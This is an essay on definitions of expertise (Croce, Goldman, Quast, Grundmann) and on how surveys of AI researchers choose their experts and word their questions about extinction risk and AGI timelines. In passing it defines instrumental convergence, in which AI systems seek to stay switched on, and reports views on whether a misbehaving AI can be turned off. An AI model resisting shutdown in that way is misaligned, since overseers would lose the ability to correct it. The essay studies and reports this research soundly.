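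A group can also be more competent than its members even when each member has all the necessary skills. Two camps of psychologists disagreed about how people stereotype social groups. One thought people judge groups by their warmth and competence. The other thought people judge them by their social and economic success and by how progressive or conservative they are. The camps designed a test together and agreed to publish the results whatever they were. They found that people also judge groups by their beliefs, which the first camp had disregarded, and by their warmth, which the second camp's way of averaging its data had hidden. Uygun Tunç suggests that such a collaboration is more reliable than either side because the members' biases counteract each other.

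On her account, a collaboration is justified in asserting a result only if it has reliable ways of producing and checking the evidence. The members who contribute substantially must also grasp how the evidence supports the result and be able to learn whether the checks have undermined it. Someone who provides merely technical services and lacks this grasp does not count as one of those members. The Foldit players are a borderline case. They did much more than provide a service, and the paper lists two of their teams among its authors, but they could have made this contribution without knowing how a model helps anyone interpret X-ray data.

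The same requirement prevents people from borrowing expertise too easily. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician, Andrew, for a friend. Whenever someone asks Max a mathematical question, Andrew gives him the answer at once. If the question is open, Max may even advance mathematics by passing on what Andrew tells him. Max is plainly not an expert, even if one could describe him and Andrew as a small team. Uygun Tunç agrees that an expert may not use another person's competence as the main source of what she asserts. But a microbiologist may rely on software that she can't check herself, because she still understands how its output bears on her question.

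So even in a team, whether we call someone an expert depends partly on what she understands, not just on whether she can contribute to an advance. Other people also usually have to consult individuals. The group that solved the protease's structure could do something that none of its members could do alone, but it needed the crystals, the game and the players all at once, and it had no reason to stay together afterwards. Somebody who wants to know whether the structure could help in designing an AIDS drug will have to ask one of the scientists, and would learn little from mimi unless mimi is a biochemist.

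## Disposition to contribute, record of contributions, or sound judgement

Croce adapted the research-based definition from a longer one in Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman's definition fits the cases of the pathologist and the injured immunologist better because it does not mention progress.

### Goldman's 2001 definition

Goldman thinks expertise involves both attainment and propensity. Attainment means possessing "a substantial body of truths in the target domain". Someone who merely avoids a few of the many false beliefs that nearly everybody holds about a subject is still not an expert. Goldman admits that the threshold is very vague. Quast adds in *Expertise* that beliefs are hard to count and that many of them may be trivial. For example, someone could acquire ten thousand true beliefs about plants by noting that each of ten thousand daisies has a yellow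 centre.

Propensity is the ability to use this knowledge to answer new questions. The expert finds the relevant part of what she knows and works out an answer, or she consults an instrument or a database for what is missing. Goldman's expert has an extensive fund of true beliefs and "skills or methods for apt and successful deployment of this knowledge to new questions". Denny, who memorised the physiology answers, has the true beliefs but not the skills, so he is a problem for Goldman's later account of what experts believe but not for this one.

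Attainment in this sense is not a record of contributions. Other people discovered most of the truths an expert knows, and a doctor can know a great deal of medicine without having added to it.

Croce defines an expert by the propensity and makes the attainment a condition for having it. He also changes what counts as a new question. For Goldman, a question only has to be new to the person answering it. One of his examples is a doctor working out which of tens of thousands of medicines will relieve a patient's ailment. The question can be new to that doctor even if other doctors already know the answer. Croce's experts have to answer questions "under dispute in D", which nobody has settled. Goldman uses a similar phrase, but he was describing rival experts who give a layperson different answers, and they need not be doing research.

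Goldman also writes that experts can "generate new knowledge". This phrase could describe research, which would support Croce, but it also fits a pathologist who finds that a lump is malignant, since nobody knew that before.

On the 2001 definition, the pathologist is an expert, and so is the immunologist on the morning after her accident, because she still has her knowledge and can apply it to a visitor's question. The definition works less well for the Linear A scholar. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a lot about both, while someone who knows only about the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Since nobody knows what the tablets mean, the Linear A scholar may be an expert only in the weak sense,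 which also includes a phrenologist who has read all of Gall.

### Being able to contribute and having contributed

The research-based definition allows two readings. On the dispositional reading, S is an expert in D at time *t* if and only if S is able at *t* to contribute to the epistemic progress of D, even if S has never done so. On the record reading, S is an expert in D at *t* if and only if S has contributed to the epistemic progress of D by *t*, even if S can no longer do so.

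Croce intends the dispositional reading. In his reply to Quast, he prefers an approach that gives "conceptual primacy to the dispositional component of expertise". But people often talk as if expertise depended on the record, and Croce himself cited Shyler's discoveries as the reason she is an expert in chemistry.

Suppose a doctoral student has mastered the literature and methods of her field and has drafted a proof that will settle an old dispute about magnetism, but has published nothing. On the dispositional reading, she is already an expert, provided she has acquired the ability and does not merely show promise. On the record reading, she is not yet an expert, and it is unclear whether she will become one when she finishes the proof, when a journal prints it, or when other physicists accept it. If progress belongs to a community, as Ross holds, finishing the proof is presumably not enough.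 Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but hardly any biologists saw their importance until 1900. If a contribution counts only once others take it up, Mendel was not an expert on heredity until then, sixteen years after his death.

The record reading also implies that nobody is an expert when she makes her first contribution. This gets the explanation backwards. We would like to say that the student settled the dispute partly *because* she was already an expert on magnetism, but on this reading she became an expert by settling it.

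The record reading is generous to retired scholars, since they cannot lose contributions they have already made, whereas the dispositional reading counts a retired historian as an expert only while she can still do research. The case of the injured immunologist seems to favour the record reading, which counts her as an expert after the accident because of her dozens of articles. But it would still count her as an expert if the accident had also destroyed her memory and she could no longer say what an antibody is, so it gives the right verdict on her for the wrong reason.

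A defender of the definition could count only recent contributions, such as those from the last five years. The immunologist who lost their memory would then still be an expert for up to five years, and a historian who spent six years nursing her husband would lose her expertise even though she was as able as ever.

The farmer who ploughed up an important skull is an even worse problem for the record reading, because he has contributed to palaeontology and so counts as an expert in it. The natural repair is to count only contributions that come from a person's ability. Quast makes a similar connection in *Expertise*, where he points out that the word can also refer to an expert's product, such as a report or a valuation. A museum might commission "an expertise" on a painting. Quast tentatively defines an expertise in this sense as something that somebody's competence produced, in a competent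 way. The farmer's skull fails this test. But with this repair, we need to know what the ability is before we can say which contributions belong in the record, so it would be simpler to define the expert by the ability.

### Quast's balanced account

According to Croce's summary, Quast's 2018 paper argues that expertise cannot be reduced to a disposition, the exercise of that disposition, or an expert's function alone.

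If expertise were only a function, anybody who provided translations would be an expert translator. Quast imagines the manager of a translation company who cannot translate and gives every job to freelancers he doesn't know. His clients get their translations, but he is not an expert. Quast also rejects equating expertise with its manifestation, the actual exercise of a competence. One reason to agree with him is that a translator on holiday exercises nothing but is still an expert. The record reading avoids this objection because it is based on past exercise, but it faces the problems with the student and the farmer instead.

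Quast's case against reducing expertise to a disposition is more controversial. In his example, a consultant correctly estimates the value of a wine cellar. Her client is surprised by the figure, because the former owner told him something different, and asks her to explain it. She can't or won't. Quast thinks this defeats her claim to be an expert, although she has the disposition to value cellars correctly.

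Quast therefore combines the elements, holding that someone is an objective expert for a client only if she is "undefeatedly disposed to fulfill a particular service function" for that client, adequately and at the moment of assessment. To be undefeated, she needs primary competence, which is the ability to do the job reliably, and secondary competence, which is the ability to explain it. She also needs a character that makes her willing to do both when appropriate. This is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not establish that someone is an expert. Quast had given a full definition earlier, in *Expertise*, where an expert is an authority who is competent enough to perform difficult services reliably, accurately and to her own credit, and who has a particular responsibility for them.

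The client's needs determine how good the expert has to be. Quast's father-in-law, whose hobby is handicraft, repaired a leaking drain pipe in Quast's house. Quast counts him as a private expert because he could do what Quast and his wife could not, to the standard they required.

Croce replies that this makes expertise too relative. To call both the father-in-law and a plumbing engineer experts, Quast has to give the father-in-law his own domain, such as "repairing leaky drain pipes at the Quasts' place". Domains would then multiply with people's needs. Croce's aunt Renata helps the inhabitants of a Ligurian village to "like" and comment on Facebook posts but knows little else about social networks. On Quast's account, she would be an expert in giving that help. Croce thinks this leaves nothing objective in expertise, and most people would probably agree about Renata. The father-in-law's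 case is less absurd because someone who can mend one kind of pipe can often mend others.

Croce also replies that the account is too strict. A civil engineer may know how to demolish a bridge safely, and discuss it easily with colleagues, but be hopeless at explaining the risks to local residents. She lacks secondary competence but is still an expert on demolition. Ivory Tower, the physicist, could talk about his work but refuses to. Croce adds that he still serves the public, because his cameras could help rescue teams locate people in dangerous terrain. So even if we judge experts by their service, an expert can serve the public by inventing something useful without talking about it.

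The case of Ivory Tower shows convincingly that experts need not be willing to explain themselves. It does not help us choose between the other views, because he can advance optics, has probably done so, and presumably judges questions about optics very well. The case of the wine consultant is more instructive. In a note, Croce reports Quast's suggestion that we may consider her an expert by default and stop doing so when she refuses to explain. That describes what her client may reasonably believe. If she reached the right figure by skill, she was an expert all along, and her silence only deprived the client of a reason to think so. Treating expertise as a record of contributions involves a similar confusion of what makes someone an expert with what shows that she is one.

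### A record as evidence

Suppose two chemists have the same training and are equally knowledgeable and able. Both planned the same experiment. One finished it and published the result, but the other's laboratory burned down before she could start. A company that knew all this would have no reason to prefer the first chemist's advice. In practice, companies prefer people with publications because they rarely know how able the candidates are.

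Finishing an experiment teaches a chemist things that planning it does not, such as how often an exciting result vanishes on the second attempt, so a record can be a cause of ability as well as a sign of it. But if the first chemist learned something, the two are no longer equally able, and the company should prefer her for what she learned.

It makes sense to say that somebody was already an expert on whales when she made her first discovery about them. This suggests that "expert" is not a title defined by a person's record, unlike "Nobel laureate", which nobody can be before winning a Nobel Prize.

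If a record is evidence, we can ask how strong it is. Imagine a field with 10,000 researchers, of whom one in ten is capable of advancing it. Over five years, 60 per cent of the capable researchers make a contribution. So do 5 per cent of the others, by luck or because somebody tells them exactly what to do. The figures are invented, but they make the reasoning visible. There are 1,000 capable researchers, and 600 of them contribute. Of the other 9,000, 450 contribute. Someone who has contributed is therefore one of 1,050 people, 600 of whom are capable, so the probability that she is capable is

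0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

A contribution raises the probability that a person is capable from 10 per cent to 57 per cent. Among the 8,950 people who have contributed nothing, 400 are capable, so the lack of a contribution lowers the probability to 4.5 per cent.

Now suppose that the field has stalled and contributions are ten times rarer for everyone. Then 6 per cent of the capable researchers contribute (60 people), as do 0.5 per cent of the others (45 people), so a contribution still raises the probability that a person is capable to 57 per cent. But of the 9,895 people without a contribution, 940 are capable, or 9.5 per cent. Having contributed nothing is now almost no evidence against a person, because hardly anybody has contributed.

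| | Lively field | Stalled field |
|---|---|---|
| Capable researchers who contribute in five years | 60% | 6% |
| Other researchers who contribute in five years | 5% | 0.5% |
| Probability that a contributor is capable | 57% | 57% |
| Probability that a non-contributor is capable | 4.5% | 9.5% |

How strongly a contribution indicates capability depends on how much more likely capable people are to contribute than others. In both fields they are twelve times as likely, so a contribution is equally strong evidence in each. But the ratio could differ between fields, because people may still contribute by luck after the good questions have run out. For example, farmers might keep ploughing up skulls when palaeontologists had nothing left to settle. If 5 per cent of the others still contributed in the stalled field, 450 of them would contribute, compared with only 60 capable people, and a contribution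 would raise the probability that someone is capable to no more than 12 per cent.

An achievement is better evidence of capability when it is hard to reach by luck. Goldman's example is landing a spacecraft on the moon. There are endless possible sequences of steps and nearly all of them fail, so a team that finds one that works has probably not guessed it. In the lively field, if 60 per cent of the capable still made a certain kind of contribution but only 0.5 per cent of the others could, someone who had made one would have a 93 per cent probability of being capable. Repeated contributions are also stronger evidence than a single one. At the original rates, someone who contributes in each of two five-year periods has a 94 per cent probability of being capable. This assumes that a person who has been lucky once is no more likely to be lucky again, which is false of a farmer who owns a fossil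 bed.

The same figures show that a record of contributions would be a poor definition of expertise. In the lively field, it would count 450 people without the ability as experts and exclude 400 who have it. In the stalled field, it would exclude 940 of the 1,000 capable researchers because of the state of the field.

### A record of being right

A record can consist of correct statements as well as contributions. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip contrasts a status conception, on which experts are people the public treats as authorities, with a reliability conception, on which an expert "actually has a reliable track record of being right" about a subject in her public statements. The pathologist has such a record, although she has never contributed to research.

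A record of being right is also better as evidence of expertise than as a definition of it. A pathologist on her first day at work has no record, but she may already read slides very well. A press officer who reads out a weather institute's forecasts has an excellent record but may know nothing about the weather.

Worsnip himself worries that laypeople cannot check an expert's record. To find out whether the expert was right, they need another way of knowing the answer, and if they have one, they hardly need the expert. Goldman's partial solution is that a question laypeople cannot answer at one time may be easy for them to answer at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, a driver who does not know how to repair her car can tell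 whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Grundmann objects that this helps only in certain subjects, since historians, mathematicians and philosophers seldom make predictions that laypeople can later check for themselves.

Goldman adds that if people who have shown they are experts train others, their pupils probably have similar knowledge and methods. The quality of the training also matters. Training by experts therefore gives us a reason to trust the student with the draft in her desk before she has any record.

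### Judging for oneself

If both kinds of record are evidence, they must be evidence of some ability. For Croce, this is the ability to advance the field. On a competence account, it is the ability to judge the field's questions soundly on one's own, whether or not one can advance the field.

Fileva's version requires deep understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs about the subject "without relying entirely on another expert's testimony". She thinks a separate requirement of true beliefs may be unnecessary, since understanding a subject involves believing a good deal about it. But a person can understand a subject and still lack some true beliefs about it. They may understand why acids react with bases, for example, but not know whether a particular compound is an acid.

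Grundmann's free rider case shows why a condition of this kind is needed. Max gets all his answers from his mathematician friend Andrew. He is harder to exclude than Denny, who could answer only the questions on his list, because Max can answer new ones, nearly always correctly. He therefore meets even the best definition that Grundmann can construct in terms of true beliefs. Defining experts by knowledge does not exclude him either, since Max *knows* what Andrew tells him, just as most of us know our date of birth because our parents told us.

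Max's case is also awkward for Goldman's 2001 definition. Goldman allows an expert to consult external data-banks, and Andrew is an exceptionally good one. Goldman could answer that Max has no fund of mathematical truths of his own, but Max would have a large one after ten years of asking questions.

Grundmann's own definition excludes Max because it requires a person's competence to come from having more evidence than the majority and reasoning better from it, whereas Max's competence comes from knowing Andrew. Unlike Fileva, Grundmann does not require understanding.

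Both versions give a sensible verdict on the injured immunologist, whose expertise fades at the speed of her field and does not vanish overnight.

### Difficulties for competence accounts

It is hard to say how independent an expert has to be. Fileva deliberately leaves this open, trusting that we have a good enough sense of the difference between forming a belief oneself and relying entirely on somebody else. But excluding only people who rely entirely on others would count too many people as experts. If Max checks the addition in the last line of one of Andrew's proofs, he no longer relies on Andrew entirely, but he is still not a mathematician. Requiring experts not to rely on others at all would exclude almost every scientist. As Uygun Tunç points out, the typical scientific expert today depends on complex instruments and numerous other experts. A climate scientist, for example, uses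 temperature readings taken by thousands of strangers.

The climate scientist, however, can work out what the readings imply, and she would notice if a thermometer in Norway reported 60 degrees. Max would believe Andrew if he said that 91, which is 7 × 13, was prime. Whether a person can use what others tell her, and catch some of their mistakes, seems to matter more than how much she receives from them. This ability is a matter of degree, and there are borderline cases such as Collins. Everything he knew about gravitational-wave detectors came from physicists, but he could use it to answer new questions.

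A more skilled free rider is a problem for Grundmann. Max's sister Nora has twenty friends who are mathematicians and who often disagree. She cannot follow their proofs, but she has learned which of them are careful, which exaggerate, and who knows most about what. When she says that a theorem is true, she is nearly always right. Worsnip notes that a reliable person's word is itself evidence in a perfectly good sense. If so, Nora has more evidence about mathematics than most people, and she is better than most at reasoning from it. She then meets Grundmann's definition of an expert on mathematics, though she seems to be an expert only on mathematicians.

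Grundmann can reply that he means the kind of evidence mathematicians use, and he does speak of mathematical evidence when he explains why Max fails. This reply excludes Nora, but it has to allow for the testimony that mathematicians themselves use, for instance when they cite a theorem whose proof they have never read. A good mathematician probably relies on Nora's skill quite often, but also has another skill that Nora lacks.

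Lackey describes a doctor so modest that she doubts her own diagnoses and therefore doesn't believe them, although she reliably tells her patients what is wrong. Fileva requires justified beliefs, so this doctor may not qualify as an expert. This is easy to fix by asking instead whether a person can work out sound answers, even if she doesn't believe them. Someone who merely repeats a textbook would not qualify, because she has not worked the answers out.

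Another difficulty is how well an expert has to judge. Fileva remarks that Democritus, who taught that everything is made of atoms, may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, and that this does not make him an expert on what matter is made of. So a comparison with other people is not enough, and competence accounts need a fixed standard, as Goldman's did. Grundmann's standard is that experts must be good enough for laypeople to defer to them. This rules out anyone who is right less than half the time on yes-or-no questions, since they would do worse than a coin toss, but it leaves open how much more accurate an expert must be.

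Competence accounts can explain much of the difference between a historian and an enthusiast who has read all the historian's books, though a supporter of Croce may also feel that they lose this distinction, which made his definition attractive. If somebody brings in a charter that no book mentions, only the historian can judge whether it is genuine. If the enthusiast could judge this as reliably as the historian, it would no longer be obvious that she isn't an expert, even if she would never think of a question worth researching.

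The two views are closest on unsettled questions. Someone who could reliably answer a disputed question on her own could also advance the field, under Croce's clause about true answers, as long as she could tell people the answer. His definition therefore nearly requires sound judgement about open questions, but not about settled ones. A person with an open question has more reason to care about research ability than a patient with a lump does. Even on open questions, though, sound judgement sometimes means recognising that the evidence does not decide the matter. A Linear A scholar who tells visitors that nobody can read the tablets shows sound judgement without advancing the field.

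### The cases compared

Most of the people in the table below are counterexamples to Croce's definition, so the selection unfairly favors the competence account. Nora is included because she is a problem for that account. The last column gives the verdict that seems most natural in each case, though readers may disagree with some verdicts, especially those on the student and Collins.

| Case | Able to contribute | Has contributed | Judges soundly on their own | Seems to be an expert |
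|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted student before her first paper | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Retired historian who could still do research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biologist who has read nothing since 1995 | Not without long retraining | Yes | On older questions | On older questions |
| Immunologist just after her accident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathologist who would miss a new disease | No | No | Yes | Yes |
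| Algebra lecturer without creativity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collins on gravitational waves | No | No | Borderline | Borderline |
| Chess analyst after the tables are complete | No | Only if she solved positions earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Linear A scholar | Only on small questions | Only on small questions | Yes, except on what the texts mean | Yes |
| Gall on character and skulls | No | No | No | No |
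| Farmer who ploughed up a skull | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hardy on genetics in 1908 | Yes, if someone brings him the problem | Yes | Only on the mathematics | No |
| Skilled Foldit player on structural biology | Yes, within the game | Some have | No | No |
| Denny on physiology | No | No | No | No |
| Max on mathematics | Only through Andrew | Only through Andrew | No | No |
| Nora on mathematics | No | No | Depends on whether testimony counts as evidence | No |

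## How surveys and expert panels on AI choose their experts

Newspapers often report what "AI experts" think about the future of AI, including how likely they consider a catastrophe. Survey organisers cannot test thousands of strangers for sound judgement, so they invite people based on something easier to check, such as a published paper, a job or a good forecasting record. In practice, this criterion becomes their definition of an expert, even if they didn't intend to give one, and a different criterion might have led newspapers to report different views.

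### Authors of recent papers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 per cent (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

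One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together, respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance of being possible by 2042. Another question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

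AI Impacts in effect uses the record reading, with a time limit of one year. Someone who published at these venues in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2023 did not qualify, while someone who only cleaned the data for a 2023 paper and was listed ninth of its twelve authors did. People who do research but don't publish it are missing too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff may have used the newest systems months before anyone outside. The list also omits researchers who left the field before 2023 and, unless they have a qualifying paper, people who study AI policy or make forecasts for a living.

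Company staff are hard to sample fairly. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed to talk, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative.

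Anyone can at least check an author list. AI Impacts could not fill it with people whose views it liked, and it can put the same questions to a similar group each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous survey, from autumn 2023. It had 2,778 respondents from the same six venues, 15 per cent of those contacted. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2047, and their median answer to the question about extinction was 5 per cent. The 50 per cent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022, so it moved one year earlier in six years and then eighteen years earlier over the next two surveys.

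Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer, so their views are unknown. About 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent. If people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only about 34 per cent of those invited held it. If they were half as likely to reply, about 68 per cent did. In 2023, most of the groups that AI Impacts compared had replied at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but comparing groups such as countries or career stages cannot rule out a difference between worried and unworried people.

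### Working researchers and students

A team at University College London surveyed a wider group of over 4,000 AI researchers in academia, industry and government, from more than 90 countries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes them as the people closest to the technology and most influential in steering it. Choosing people by their current work fits the dispositional reading fairly well, since people who do research for a living can presumably contribute to the field. It leaves out former researchers, as well as forecasters and policy specialists who don't do AI research.

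The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or the effect on jobs (7 per cent). Another 4 per cent named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. Karanam presents these results as a corrective to headlines about extinction.

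It corrects the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely. The same researcher could have told AI Impacts that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and told the London team that misinformation worries her most. Karanam herself says that the value of the answers does not lie in their predictive power.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field set a lower bar, requiring either one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role. He emailed 1,090 people and ended up with 111 respondents. Most of the people he emailed were authors at NeurIPS, one of AI Impacts' six venues, but he also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded his work. His criteria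 admit an engineer or a gifted student who has never published, but still exclude forecasters and policy specialists with no background in machine learning.

Some 77 per cent of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

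Field is best known for finding that many experts knew little about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. In his abstract, he writes that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" it, but in his results section he reports that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and that 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably more.

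Many were also unfamiliar with other safety concepts. By the same measure, 33 per cent did not know the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests), and 58 per cent did not know scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people). But 43 per cent also did not know empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so some of the ignorance that Field found is ordinary specialisation.

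Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts about technology, three of them warnings, and none clearly changed people's opinions. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because one short text is not enough to teach someone a subject.

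If the 111 respondents were a random sample, the 21 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to show that most machine-learning researchers do not know instrumental convergence well. The sample is much too small for comparisons between groups within it. For example, 15 per cent of respondents familiar with scalable oversight thought that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others, but that 15 per cent is about four people. The average scores for safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered. The sample was also not random, as Field acknowledges, because people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

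### Forecasters, economists and policy staff

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has been questioning a standing panel of experts since the summer of 2025 and does not require them to have contributed to AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered questions for that autumn's report on AI in science. They were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy organisations, so fewer than half came from computer science or industry. This selection comes closer to a competence account of expertise, because economists and policy researchers may judge the effects of AI well without being able to build it. But an able engineer with no established position still has no obvious way to join such a panel.

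The institute also surveys superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and included 58 of them in that round. They qualify by a record of accurate forecasts, which AI Impacts does not require, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for several years in geopolitics, but that evidence doesn't show whether their skill carries over to AI. The same paper reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. This takes more thought than ticking a box but may deter busy researchers at AI companies.

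The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

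METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for a smaller pilot study with the institute. The specialists' expertise may match the question most closely, but eight people are too few to represent a larger group.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose a broad panel of 272 people from 37 countries, including policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent. A Delphi panel tests whether people can learn from colleagues in other fields,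 but it can also spread a mistake among them.

At the other extreme, *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write for the public, invited five experts in October 2025 to discuss whether AI poses an existential risk. An editor needs contributors who can explain themselves to laypeople, so this selection fits Goldman's novice-oriented definition better than Croce's. Shyler, the chemist who cannot talk to outsiders, would be unsuitable for such an article. If one of the five changed their mind, the result would move by 20 percentage points, so their reasons are more useful to readers than the count.

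### Similar questions with different meanings

Comparing these results to find out which experts are most worried is usually a mistake, because the questions differ as much as the respondents do. The table gives some of the questions about risk.

| Who answered | What the organisers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' authors, 2024 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
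| AI Impacts' authors, 2023 | The same | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts' authors, 2023 | Chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts' authors, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5% |
| London team's researchers | What worries you most about AI? | 3% name existential risk |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 risks |

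The MIT panel put many risks of catastrophe above 10 per cent within about five years, which may make it look the most alarmed. But the organisers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One very expensive cyberattack would qualify even if it posed no danger of human extinction.

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience AI Impacts' question, with a small addition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the gap. However, they also chose from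 ranges instead of writing their own numbers, and they answered over two years later, when AI systems could do far more.

Dates for AGI are also hard to compare. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of them think AGI already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects it in 2050. Much of this difference may come from how each survey defined AGI. Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far lower standard than the Institute's requirement that it beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

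The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that organisers can misread their own questions. The institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, but an expected share is not a probability, just as expecting a party to get 30 per cent of the vote does not mean giving it a 30 per cent chance of winning. The institute revised its report after a critic objected.

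Most of these surveys also ask for a number, which a careful person may be unable to give. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the likelihood at 60 to 80 per cent and others thought the risk was low, but a third group said that we know far too little to estimate it. This group may resemble the Linear A scholar who tells visitors that nobody can read the tablets, and a table of medians would leave them out.

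### How well AI experts predict AI

A researcher who publishes a better image classifier has shown that she can improve image classifiers. If somebody then asks her about human extinction, she is outside her field, a little like Hardy when he wrote about heredity, except that he had already solved the problem he was writing about. The future of AI also depends on economics, politics and how companies behave. Grace and colleagues accept this, and say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting. They still think that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

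The survey results give some reason to doubt the experts' forecasts. AI Impacts asked separately when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and when every occupation would be fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should come at roughly the same time, yet the 2024 respondents put a 50 per cent chance of full automation at 2098, 56 years after high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not fully explain it. They also found that the 50 per cent date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

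In 2023, the median estimate was 10 per cent for people causing their own extinction by failing to control AI, but 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because it is one way the second could happen. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But as a group they seem to have reacted to the wording, perhaps because a disaster is easier to imagine when its cause is described.

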